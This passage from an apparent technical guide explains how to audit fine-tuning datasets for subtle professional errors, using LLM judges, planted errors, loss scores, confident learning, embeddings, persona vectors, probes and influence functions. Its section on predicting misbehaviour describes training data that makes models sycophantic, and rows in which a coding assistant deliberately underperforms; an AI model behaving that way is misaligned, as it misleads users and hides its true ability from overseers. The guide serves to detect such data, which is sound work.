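The rest of the answer is correct, including the 10 mg dose, and a layperson would see nothing odd about a daily tablet. An expert given this record can confirm the error in seconds.

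The statement that most answers are correct is there to reduce false alarms. It may also make the judge miss more errors, so the auditor should test each version of the prompt on planted errors before using it.

### Several runs or several models

Running the same model again adds little if its output barely varies. In the climate-policy experiment, three runs of GPT-4o at the least random setting gave the same result for 32 of the 33 planted flaws. A judge from a different developer is more likely to find flaws the first model missed. Warner and colleagues paired GPT-5 mini with a Google or xAI model for most of their open-ended tests. They chose the judges by having people blindly compare the candidates' verdicts on the questions where the candidates disagreed most.

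Suppose two judges each have a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 8%, and their mistakes are independent. The auditor can send experts the rows that either judge flags or only the rows that both flag.

| Rows sent to experts | Wrong rows | Correct rows | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one particular judge | 225 | 776 | 22% |
| Flagged by either judge | 281 | 1,490 | 16% |
| Flagged by both judges | 169 | 62 | 73% |

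Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so the second one will find fewer new errors than this, and both will flag more of the same correct rows. The auditor can combine the two rules by having experts start with the rows that both judges flagged and then review the other flagged rows as the budget allows.

### Setting the threshold on planted errors

To choose the probability at which a row goes to an expert, the auditor measures the judge's recall on the planted errors and its false positive rate on rows that experts have confirmed as correct. The table shows invented but plausible results for the medical dataset. The middle row matches the example check from the first section.

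| Flag rows at or above | Recall | False positive rate | Rows flagged | Cost of expert checks | Cost per additional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 2% | 344 | $1,720 | $11 |
| 50 | 75% | 8% | 1,001 | $5,005 | $44 |
| 20 | 90% | 20% | 2,210 | $11,050 | $134 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 finds 45 more errors at $134 each, less than half the $278 per error for one doctor who reads every row. The calculation assumes that the experts recognise every flagged error. If they recognised only 60%, the additional errors would cost about $224 each. A threshold of 20 therefore makes sense for doses, and 80 may be enough for advice on common coughs.

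If measured recall is 75% on 100 planted errors, true recall could be anywhere from about 65% to 83%. The auditor should set some planted errors aside while adjusting the prompt and threshold, and use only those for the final measurement. Otherwise the prompt may fit the particular errors in the test and do worse on the rest of the data.

### FinED-Bench

FinED-Bench, built by He and colleagues, draws on 973 Chinese financial documents of nine types, including research reports, insurance contracts and prospectuses. The researchers used documents published after February 2025 so that the models could not have seen them in training. GPT-4o inserted errors based on examples from financial experts, then checked whether the errors fitted the context. Five experts reviewed the errors, with three reading each one, and kept 4,123 of them.

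The errors fall into 15 types at three levels of difficulty. A model got credit only if it extracted the right sentence and chose the right type. Two second-year finance students did the same task on 100 of the documents.

| Level of error | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o precision | Students' recall | Students' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
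| Reasoning across the document | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors than the students at every level, but most of its flags were wrong. Its overall figures imply between four and five wrong flags per document. Some of these pointed to a real error but gave it the wrong type. For example, GPT-4o flagged "square meters per day" as a measure of waste incineration, but labeled it a formatting error. That flag would still help an auditor, so the precision in the table somewhat understates how useful the flags are.

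The recall may be overstated, because GPT-4o wrote and screened the errors that it later had to find. GPT-4o found 90% of wrong units, but only 27% of incorrect legal references and 22% of calculation errors. A program that recomputes the totals would check calculations better than a language model judge.

Reasoning before answering raised the F1 score of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 27% to 43%. Fine-tuning on about 18,000 passages, nearly half of them with inserted errors, raised it to 54%, above GPT-4o's 48%. But the same procedure produced the training and test errors, so the model may partly have learned what inserted errors look like.

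GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now several generations old. The newest model He and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from 2025. On a separate set of 56 English documents with 198 errors, it found 50% of the errors, and 57% of its flags were correct. Current models probably do better overall, so these results are most useful as a guide to which errors are hard to find.

### Newer results in medicine and science

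Ahmed and colleagues report GPT-5's accuracy on MEDEC and its recall for each type of error, which are enough to calculate its false positive rate. The table compares it with GPT-4.1 and the benchmark's two doctors. Both models had ten similar solved cases in the prompt. The last column shows the precision each reader would have on the medical dataset, where 3% of rows are wrong.

| Reader | Wrong texts flagged | Faulty sentence named | Correct texts flagged | Precision at 3% wrong |
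|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 87% | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 62% | 21% | 9% |
| Doctor 1 | 81% | 66% | 22% | 10% |
| Doctor 2 | 71% | 66% | 28% | 7% |

GPT-5 found and located more errors than either doctor, but it also flagged almost half of the correct texts. On the medical dataset, it would flag about 4,900 rows, and a flag would only raise a row's chance of being wrong from 3% to 6%. A pass would be more useful, because only about 15 of the roughly 5,000 rows it accepted would be wrong (0.3%).

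The solved cases may have contributed to the false alarms. They came from MEDEC's training set, in which 56% of texts contain an error, so a model that learned from them would tend to flag many texts as wrong. An auditor should probably use solved cases in which most texts are correct.

Warner and colleagues tested 2025 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only on the MEDEC texts made from examination questions. They report a combined score from LLM judges. The score is useful for ranking models, but an auditor can't derive recall or a false positive rate from it.

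False positive rates also vary widely between subjects. In Recchia and colleagues' tests, o3-mini flagged none of the 62 correct medical answers, but it rejected 23% of correct mathematics solutions and 44% of correct solutions to graduate-level science questions. Because the medical sample was so small, the true rate there could still be almost 5%, which would mean over 450 false alarms in the medical dataset. The best model depended on the profession. In law, o3-mini was unusually bad at identifying errors, and the Claude models did best.

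### Errors that judges miss

The most worrying errors are those the judge has also learned. If a popular misconception appears often in training text, the model that wrote a row and the model that checks it may both repeat it. Having the judge answer the question first doesn't help, because its answer will agree with the row. The risk is greatest when both models come from the same family, since they are likely to have similar training data.

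Testing a judge on planted errors can hide this weakness. A model that writes a wrong answer on request could usually have given the right one, so a similar model can recognise the error. A judge might catch 90% of planted errors but only 10% of the misconceptions it has learned. If those misconceptions make up 40% of natural errors, and the judge catches the rest at the 90% rate, its recall on natural errors will be only 58%.

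There is little direct evidence on how common shared errors are. GPT-4 wrote the medical answers in Recchia and colleagues' test, and GPT-4o caught only 48% of the flawed ones. But o3-mini, also from OpenAI, caught 78%, while Meta's Llama 3.3 caught 24%, so ability seems to have mattered more here than a common developer. The researchers deliberately chose questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, so the results are weak evidence about an ordinary dataset.

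An auditor can measure how often the judge accepts its own mistakes. The judge answers the questions in the trusted set without seeing the official answers, and experts confirm which of its answers are wrong. The auditor then plants those wrong answers in the data. If the judge accepts most of them, only a good reference, a different model or an expert is likely to catch similar errors in the real rows.

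Judges also miss omissions, because an omission leaves no sentence to quote. GPT-4o found only 49% of the omitted financial details in FinED-Bench, and Qwen3-14B found 19%. A methotrexate answer could give the correct weekly dose and contain only true sentences, but leave out the warning about fever. The prompt above therefore has the judge list the necessary warnings before it reads the answer.

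An answer can also reach the right conclusion for a wrong reason. For example, a medical row might recommend the right drug but misstate how it works. Recchia and colleagues tested whether models and human programmers could spot a similar error in explanations that correctly stated whether a program worked but misdescribed its faults. The best model identified the problem in 24% of cases, and the programmers did in 26%.

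Long texts make every kind of error harder to find. In FinED-Bench, the best F1 score was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. He and colleagues compared error positions for nine models, and six did worst on errors in the middle of a document. *FLAWS* (2025) inserted errors into scientific papers, and the leading models of the time identified at most 39.1% of them, even with ten guesses per paper. Most medical answers are a paragraph or two long, but a legal dataset may contain whole contracts.

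Splitting a contract into sections would give the judge less text to read at once but hide contradictions between sections. An auditor could have the judge check each section separately and then compare all the dates, amounts and defined terms across the whole document.

### Correct rows that look wrong

Judges often flag correct but unfamiliar statements. GPT-4o marked "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's 2024 annual report and first-quarter 2025 report, probably because most of its training text was older. A judge could reject a new guideline for the same reason. Routine text can also cause false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes changed correct standard sentences such as "The patient was started on lisinopril."

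This matters most if the organisation deletes flagged rows without expert review. Organisations often fine-tune a model to teach it recent or specialised knowledge that general models lack, and a general model is likely to flag the rows that contain this knowledge. Deleting them would remove some of the most valuable data along with the errors.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a poor substitute for a judge because it is trained to detect harmful content, and most professional errors don't resemble harmful content. The methotrexate answer is polite, recommends blood tests and shows no bad intent, yet following it could kill the patient. In the test described earlier, Llama Guard flagged almost none of the false facts. A dataset may pass such a filter and still contain all 300 of its wrong answers.

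### Predicting misbehaviour from the whole dataset

Chen and colleagues instead used language models to predict which kinds of misbehaviour a dataset would cause. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They established the right answers by fine-tuning the models and giving them 200 multiple-choice questions on each kind of misbehaviour.

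In one question, a user asks the AI to agree that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is bold and smart. One of the four possible replies praises the idea, and the other three urge caution or diversification. Misbehaviour counted as having emerged if the model chose replies like the one praising the idea significantly more often after training, and the increase was larger than harmless training would produce.

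Their forecasting method has several steps. GPT-5 first searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 rows and writes a report on suspicious patterns. A model then uses the report to score how consistently the data encourages each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, combines four numbers into a probability:

P(misbehaviour emerges) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

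Here α is how often this misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs, γ is the dataset's score for it, B is the dataset's highest score for any misbehaviour, and b is how often the model misbehaved this way before training. The researchers fitted the weights w on weaker models and tested the forecasts on five stronger ones, using held-out datasets.

The method reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the best model asked directly for a forecast. Reading the data helped, since the AUC was 0.74 without the two dataset scores. The forecasts mostly reflect how hazardous a dataset is in general and do little to explain why one model would react differently from another.

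Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to help a judge filter individual rows. They mixed 500 harmless rows with 250 of sycophantic business advice and 250 in which a coding assistant deliberately underperformed. Adding the forecasts and the reasoning behind them to the judge's prompt raised its F1 score from 0.66 to 0.75. Its recall on the coding rows rose from 2% to 21%, but it still missed most of them.

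The benefits for the trained models were less clear. The researchers filtered 1,000 rows of UltraChat, a public set of conversations that had passed OpenAI's content filter, and removed 244. On the multiple-choice test, four models trained on the remaining rows misbehaved less than models trained on the full set, though mostly by very small amounts. The filter did better than deleting 244 rows at random for two models and worse for GPT-4.1. The fourth model had almost no misbehaviour to remove. The researchers also tested each version of GPT-4.1 in 1,500 open-ended conversations. The version trained on the filtered data scored slightly better than the one trained on the full set, but the difference was within the margin of error.

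These forecasts are about behaviour, so they would not identify a wrong methotrexate dose. Reading the whole dataset before judging single rows may still help a factual audit. A model could first look for patterns, such as one contractor who repeatedly confuses daily and weekly doses, and the judge could then read each row with that warning in its prompt. Chen and colleagues didn't test this on factual errors, so an auditor should use planted errors to check that the warning raises recall by more than it raises false alarms.

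## Anomaly detection with loss, disagreement and activations

An LLM judge gives a verdict that an expert can read and check. Cheaper methods give each row only a number, such as how improbable its answer is or how far the row lies from its neighbours. The auditor ranks the rows by that number and sends the top-ranked ones to experts.

Most of these methods find unusual rows, but subtle errors usually read like the correct answers around them. If a contractor makes the same mistake 40 times, those 40 rows also resemble each other. A correct answer about a rare disease, however, stands out. An auditor who deleted the most unusual rows could lose good data and keep most of the errors.

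This objection is weaker for scores that compare a row with a specific reference, such as another row on the same question or a strong model's own answer, because a row with a subtle error can differ from the reference on the fact it gets wrong.

### Loss and perplexity

The simplest score is the training loss from the first section, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Researchers often report its exponential, the perplexity:

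perplexity(x, y) = exp(−(1 ÷ T) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty per token was equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. The auditor needs access to a model's token probabilities but doesn't need reference answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses this formula to check one model's answer with a second model. A high value means that the second model assigned low probabilities, on average, to the tokens in that answer.

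Averaging loss over all the tokens in an answer hides small errors. In the methotrexate row from the previous section, the error is the word "day" in "once a day". Suppose the answer has 40 tokens, and the model gives "day" a probability of 0.02 and every other token 0.5. The perplexity is 2.17. If the answer had "week" instead, also with a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2.00. A correct answer in slightly unusual English, with a probability of 0.4 for each token, has a perplexity of 2.5, so it looks more suspicious than the answer with the fatal error.

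An auditor could instead use the lowest probability of any token, which would pick out "day" but also many unfamiliar drug names. *Donkii* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) tested both scores, along with the average token probability, on three general-purpose fine-tuning datasets. It measured average precision, which is higher when errors appear earlier in the ranked list. For a random order, average precision is about equal to the proportion of test examples that contain errors. The table shows each score's result at the model size where it did best.

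| Dataset | Type of error | Random order | Perplexity | Lowest token probability | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | Inserted | 50% | 76% | 59% | 84% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Natural | 35% | 33% | 35% | 48% |
| Alpaca | Natural | 45% | 55% | 51% | 55% |

Average token probability did best, but it beat a random order by 34 percentage points on inserted errors and by only 10 to 13 on natural ones. On Super-Natural Instructions, perplexity did worse than a random order at every model size. Many of the errors, such as missing information or an answer in the wrong format, were also cruder than a wrong dose. For the 14 Alpaca rows with factual or arithmetical errors, average precision was 56%, compared with 30% for a random order. This is encouraging, but 14 rows are too few to support a firm conclusion.

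Loss works better when the answer is a single label. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned classifiers and ranked items outside the training data by loss. One of their datasets, Recon, consists of 1,279 legal documents that non-experts labelled and experts relabelled. With a single model, checking as many of the highest-loss documents as there were errors would find 46% of the errors, and checking twice as many would find 62%. With several models combined, the figures were 38% and 69%.

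That recall was measured on professional text, but it doesn't transfer to free-text answers. The loss on a Recon document depends only on the probability of the label, so phrasing can't dilute it. Fine-tuning rows whose answer is a billing code or a multiple-choice letter are similar, but the loss on a paragraph of medical advice also depends on how the advice is phrased.

To reduce the effect of phrasing, an auditor can compare two versions of the same sentence:

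score = log p(alternative answer | x) − log p(supplied answer | x)

If the versions differ only in "week" and "day", and the tokens after that word are equally likely in both, the score is log(0.5 ÷ 0.02), or about 3.2. The alternative can be a strong model's own answer. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure what a model believed before fine-tuning. The model separated wrong answers from correct ones more clearly when the wrong answers were worse, so mild errors were the hardest to detect even in a direct comparison. They didn't use the comparison to search a dataset for errors.

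Loss is also a poor guide to which wrong rows do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues found that a row's loss and length were both weak predictors of how much it contributed to emergent misalignment.

### Errors that repeat

Chong and colleagues also show how consistent errors escape a loss ranking. They used tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech. In one version of the data, 5% of the labels were wrong, mostly because the researchers had copied the mistakes of individual annotators. In the other, the labels came from a majority vote of crowd workers, who disagreed with the experts on 20% of words.

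| Source of errors | Share of labels wrong | Errors found by checking as many words as there are errors | Errors found by checking twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | 5% | 65–66% | 88% |
| Majority of crowd workers | 20% | 47–48% | 64–65% |

In the second version, checking twice as many words means checking 40% of the data, so even a random check would have found 40% of the errors. The comparison is imperfect because the error rates differ, but the likely explanation is that a model can learn a mistake that most annotators share and then give the wrong label a high probability. As the share of these harder errors rose, the models' measured accuracy rose on test data with the same kind of errors, while their true accuracy fell.

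The same thing can happen within an audit. Suppose the auditor splits the medical rows at random into five parts, fine-tunes a model on four of them and scores the fifth. If one contractor has repeated a mistake in 40 rows, about 32 of them will be in the training parts and about eight in the part being scored, so the mistake no longer produces a high loss. Keeping all of a contractor's rows in the same part prevents this, unless other contractors make the same mistake. Scoring the rows with the original model also prevents it, but that model will also give a high loss to correct facts that are new to it.

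Averaging scores across a task may still reveal an error that repeats in its rows. Weber-Genzel and colleagues averaged the row scores within each Super-Natural Instructions task and ranked the tasks by those averages. The best average precision was 69%, compared with 48% for ranking single rows, though results for tasks and rows aren't strictly comparable. Perplexity, which had failed on single rows, worked best for ranking whole tasks.

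Averaging scores over many rows can reveal errors that are hard to detect one row at a time. Suppose wrong rows score 0.3σ higher than correct ones on average, where σ is the ordinary spread of scores between rows. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probability that a wrong row ranks above a correct one (the AUC) is only 0.58. If every row by one contractor is wrong and the scores are independent, the average of 40 such rows ranks above the average of 40 correct rows with a probability of 0.91. This falls to about 0.70 if only 40% of the contractor's rows are wrong. An auditor should therefore average scores by author, source and template as well as ranking single rows. A high average may only reflect an unusual topic or style, so it justifies reading some of the rows but not deleting them.

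### Confident learning

Confident learning compares the labels in a dataset with a model's predictions, and allows for differences in the model's confidence across labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed it in *Confident Learning* for data in which each item belongs to one of a fixed set of classes. Each item's prediction must come from a model that did not train on that item.

The method first calculates a threshold for each class j, which is the average probability the model gives to j among the items already labelled j:

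tⱼ = average of p(j | x) over items with the label j

It then counts an item labelled i as really belonging to class j if p(j | x) is at least tⱼ. If several classes meet this condition, it chooses the most probable one. Suppose an organisation has labelled six patient messages as urgent or routine.

| Message | Given label | Predicted probability of urgent | Predicted probability of routine | Counted as |
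|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent | 0.90 | 0.10 | Urgent |
| 2 | Urgent | 0.80 | 0.20 | Urgent |
| 3 | Urgent | 0.10 | 0.90 | Routine |
| 4 | Routine | 0.10 | 0.90 | Routine |
| 5 | Routine | 0.20 | 0.80 | Routine |
| 6 | Routine | 0.55 | 0.45 | Neither |

The threshold for urgent is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.60, and the threshold for routine is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.45) ÷ 3 = 0.72. Message 3 is a probable label error. The model also gives "urgent" a slightly higher probability than "routine" for message 6, but that probability, 0.55, is below the 0.60 threshold, so the method doesn't count it. Confident learning scales such counts up to the size of each class to estimate how many items of each class have each wrong label.

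Free-text answers have no such classes. Almost every medical answer in the dataset is a different string, so there is no group of examples to average into a threshold. Labelling all 10,000 rows "correct" doesn't help, because the "wrong" class would have no rows from which to compute a threshold. Someone must first label each row, for example as "agrees with the reference" or "contradicts the reference". Confident learning can then look for mistakes in those labels, so it checks the reviewers or the LLM judge rather than the answers themselves.

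Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a mislabel depends only on an item's true class, not on its content. In Northcutt and colleagues' example, a leopard is more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". Professional errors break this assumption when they cluster around one drug or one exception to a statute. On the legal documents, Chong and colleagues found 38% of the errors with their combined models, and the figure stayed at 38% when they added confident learning. Confident learning with a weaker classifier found 31%.

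Much of the other evidence for the method comes from images. Even with images, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors it identified in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, didn't match the errors people recognised.

### Outliers and contradictions between rows

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings usually have similar lists. To find outliers, the auditor converts each row into an embedding e and measures its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

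distance of row i = (1 ÷ k) × Σⱼ [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a large distance means nothing similar is nearby. The method needs an embedding model but no labels. It is well suited to finding misplaced rows, such as a question about a horse's medicine in a dataset for human patients.

Looking for outliers among embeddings is a poor way to catch a wrong dose. "Take methotrexate once a day" and "Take methotrexate once a week" differ by one word, so their embeddings are probably very close. A correct answer about a rare snakebite, meanwhile, may be flagged because it has no near neighbours. Weber-Genzel and colleagues list embedding methods among the known ways to find labelling errors, but they didn't test any on fine-tuning data.

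Bad rows can also go undetected when their nearest neighbours are other bad rows. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) added groups of foreign images to training sets, such as pictures of clothes to a set of handwritten digits. They scored each item by its influence on the model instead of using embeddings. One score was good at finding randomly flipped labels, but none could find the foreign groups. They tested only images and tabular data, so the result suggests a risk for text but doesn't measure it.

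Searching for contradictions is a more promising use of the same embeddings. The auditor embeds only the questions, finds the five most similar questions for each row, and asks an LLM judge whether the row's answer and each neighbour's answer could both be right for the same patient. If they could not, an expert reads both rows. Comparing every pair among 10,000 rows would take about 50 million judgements, but checking five neighbours per row takes at most 50,000. At less than one cent each, those cost under $500.

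A contradiction can expose an error that looks ordinary by itself. A row that gives methotrexate daily conflicts with a row that gives it weekly, however fluent both are. The recall of this check is roughly

recall = share of wrong rows with a correct near-duplicate × share of those contradictions the judge notices

If half of the 300 wrong medical rows have a correct near-duplicate and the judge flags 80% of the contradictions, the check finds 120 errors. If each error contradicts a different row, experts would have to read about 240 rows to confirm them. They would also read some false alarms, because adults and children can need different doses.

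The check cannot catch an error in a question that appears only once, where a single false row may do the most harm. It also misses a mistake that every neighbouring row repeats. A strong model's answer helps because it gives every row at least one answer to compare with. The two checks fail on different errors. The strong model may repeat a popular misconception that a correct row contradicts, but it may also correctly answer a question about a rare drug that appears in only one row.

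### Trait directions

Other scores use a model's activations. Researchers have found that some character traits correspond roughly to directions among these numbers. Runjin Chen and co-workers, who introduced the method in 2025, call such a direction a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a program can build one from nothing more than a description of the trait. The program has a model answer questions in a way that shows the trait and in a way that doesn't, and subtracts one set of average activations from the other:

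v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) averages activations over the tokens of the answer and leaves out the prompt. If a(x, y) is that average for a row with prompt x and answer y, the simple score is the dot product

simple score = v · a(x, y)

A high score means that the answer resembles text with the trait. But the subject alone can raise it. A careful answer about poisoning may score high on "evil" because of its vocabulary. The projection difference corrects for this by subtracting the score of y′, the model's own answer to the same prompt:

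projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Suppose a correct answer about an overdose scores 4.0 and the model's own answer scores 3.9, a difference of 0.1. Suppose also that a bad answer about a cold scores 2.5 and the model's own answer scores 1.0, a difference of 1.5. The overdose row ranks first by the simple score, but the bad advice ranks first by the projection difference. Both methods require an open model and a trait chosen in advance, and the projection difference also requires the model to generate a fresh answer to every prompt.

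*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives the projection difference as a rough approximation to an influence score. Kowal and colleagues tested both scores on datasets that were half good and half bad by removing the highest-scoring rows and retraining. With a direction for "evil", both scores worked well on medical advice and political opinions. On mathematics mistakes, the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions and sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful rows.

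We can infer little about subtle errors from the medical result, because the bad answers were openly dangerous. One told a person with diabetes that skipping every third dose of insulin might restart natural production. The errors in the mathematics rows are closer to honest mistakes. For example, one solution doubled a number where the problem said "half as many". That error isn't malicious, so there is no obvious reason for an "evil" direction to respond to it.

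Directions for other traits may respond better to false data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared datasets that asserted a false fact with matched datasets that asserted the true one. The false datasets scored higher on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, with the largest difference on hallucination. This held for both instructed assertions and descriptions of an imagined world, so the signal seems to reflect the falsehood itself rather than an intention to deceive.

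An auditor can't easily turn this into a check on single rows, because the researchers averaged over whole datasets and had a true version of every false dataset for comparison. They also chose facts for which the model strongly preferred the truth, so the signal may be weaker for errors about obscure drugs. The scores also didn't show which false datasets would cause more misalignment.

### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

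A probe learns its direction from examples that someone has labelled, instead of from a description of a trait. A common version is a logistic regression on the activations:

P(answer is wrong) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · a(x, y) + b)))

The auditor fits the weights w and the constant b on answers known to be right or wrong, then applies the probe to every row. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an accuracy of at least 80% on general tests of true and false answers, on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If the probe had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% on the medical dataset, it would flag 240 wrong rows and 1,940 correct ones, a precision of 11%.

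*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested more directly how far a probe transfers. It took a probe for factual correctness on medical examination questions and changed one feature of the test at a time.

| Change | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialty | About 0.03 |
| Different writing style | About 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU, a general examination benchmark | 0.12 |
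| Questions from MedMCQA, another medical examination dataset | 0.21 |

A probe that began with an AUC of 0.85 would fall to 0.64 on MedMCQA, not far above guessing. A more complex classifier gave no meaningful improvement, so the probe's simplicity probably isn't the cause. These results suggest that an auditor can train one probe for several specialties but should not reuse a probe trained on another dataset. Contractors' conversational answers differ from exam questions in both style and source.

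The random sample of 500 medical rows yielded only nine confirmed errors, far too few to train a probe on a model with thousands of activations per token. The auditor can add planted errors with matching correct versions, but the probe may still learn how the auditor writes errors, so it needs to be tested on natural errors it hasn't seen. Both versions of an answer must go in the same set, either training or test.

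### Predicting behaviour from the average row

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use activations to predict what a whole dataset will do to a model. Unlike the forecasts by Chen and colleagues, which rely on a language model reading the rows, theirs work directly on the activations of the model that the organisation plans to train. They first average the activations at the last token of each row, and then add a multiple of this average to the untrained model's activations while it answers test questions:

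h = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ hᵢ

new activations = old activations + α × h

Here n is the number of rows and α sets the strength of the change. If the altered model shows a new preference, the method predicts that training will produce it. The researchers tested the method on datasets that give a model a particular preference even after people and language models have screened out related rows. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

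| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and a reading by GPT-4o predicted none of these changes. The activation method got the direction right in three cases, but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted the wrong direction for New York. The researchers tried a range of strengths and took the best result as the prediction, but an auditor who doesn't yet know how the trained model will behave has no clear way to choose the strength. The method took about 450 seconds on one chip, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for training.

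For Reagan, activations from only four rows were enough to predict an increase, because every row in the dataset carried the preference. Wang, Xu and colleagues leave mixed datasets and the search for individual bad rows to future work. In the medical dataset, the average would be

h = 0.97 × average of correct rows + 0.03 × average of wrong rows

The 300 errors would therefore have little effect on the prediction unless their activations were very different from those of the correct rows. Computing a separate average for each contractor would help if one of them had written most of the errors, but wrong doses scattered among thousands of sound answers would still barely change the average.

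## Influence functions on a pilot model

An influence score estimates a row's effect on a chosen model behaviour. Unlike the loss and activation scores in the previous section, it can connect a row to a specific result, such as a wrong dose in the model's answer to a trusted question. But someone must first train a model on the rows, so "before training" here means after a pilot run. The pilot is a low-compute trial fine-tune on the unaudited data, and the auditor discards the resulting model. LoRA reduces the compute needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the model's original weights unchanged.

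### The influence formula

Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces their use in deep learning to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. The method calculates how a trained model would change if one training row counted slightly more.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on row z of a model with weights θ. Training adjusts the weights toward the values θ̂ that minimise the average loss over all n rows. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and its average over the n rows is zero at θ̂.

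Now give row z a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, and the gradients must again sum to zero at the new position. For a small move, the average gradient changes from zero to about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. This gives

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last step turns the change in weights into a change in behaviour. Let φ be any behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the loss on a trusted answer. Then

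influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The query gradient ∇φ shows which changes in the weights would alter the behaviour. The row gradient ∇L shows which changes would make the row's answer more or less probable. The inverse Hessian between them scales down changes that would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data.

If φ is the loss on a trusted answer, a positive influence score means a row is harmful, because giving that row more weight would make the trusted answer less probable. Deleting a row is like setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in φ is the row's influence score multiplied by −1/n.

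The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, but fine-tuning usually stops before that, so the true Hessian may have no usable inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual remedy, which is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a better-behaved approximation, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model is only ever asked how many tablets to take, and its answer is its single weight, θ. The correct answer is 1. With the squared loss ½(θ − z)², the gradient for a row with answer z is θ − z, the Hessian is 1, and the trained model's answer is the average of the answers in the rows.

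One way to use the formula requires no trusted answer. Self-influence takes the row itself as the query and measures the size of the result:

self-influence of z = ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A row with high self-influence pulls the model strongly towards its own answer, against the pull of the other rows. In this small model, self-influence is (θ − z)², which is twice the loss. The table compares self-influence with each row's influence on the loss for a trusted answer of 1.

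| Answers in the data | Model's answer | Row | Self-influence | Influence on the trusted answer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1.5 | Correct (1) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1.5 | Wrong (3) | 2.25 | +0.75 |
| 1, 3, 3, 3 | 2.5 | Correct (1) | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| 1, 3, 3, 3 | 2.5 | Wrong (3) | 0.25 | +0.75 |

If three rows have the correct answer, 1, and one has the wrong answer, 3, self-influence ranks the wrong row highest. If only one row has 1 and the other three have 3, it ranks the correct row highest, and an auditor who deleted that row would remove the only right answer in the data. Self-influence measures disagreement with the other rows, so it fails when one contractor has made the same mistake throughout a topic.

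Using the trusted answer as the query identifies the wrong rows in both datasets. In the second dataset, the query gradient is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the gradient of a wrong row is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the influence is −(1.5 × −0.5) = +0.75. It no longer matters which answer is in the majority, because the auditor has supplied outside information about which answer is right.

The example also shows that the formula can underestimate the effect of a repeated error. It predicts that deleting one wrong row from the second dataset would lower the model's answer by 0.125. Adding that reduction for each of the three wrong rows predicts an answer of 2.125, but deleting all three would lower it to 1. An auditor who finds one influential row with a mistaken rule should therefore look for others with the same rule, even if their scores are modest.

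### Choosing the trusted questions

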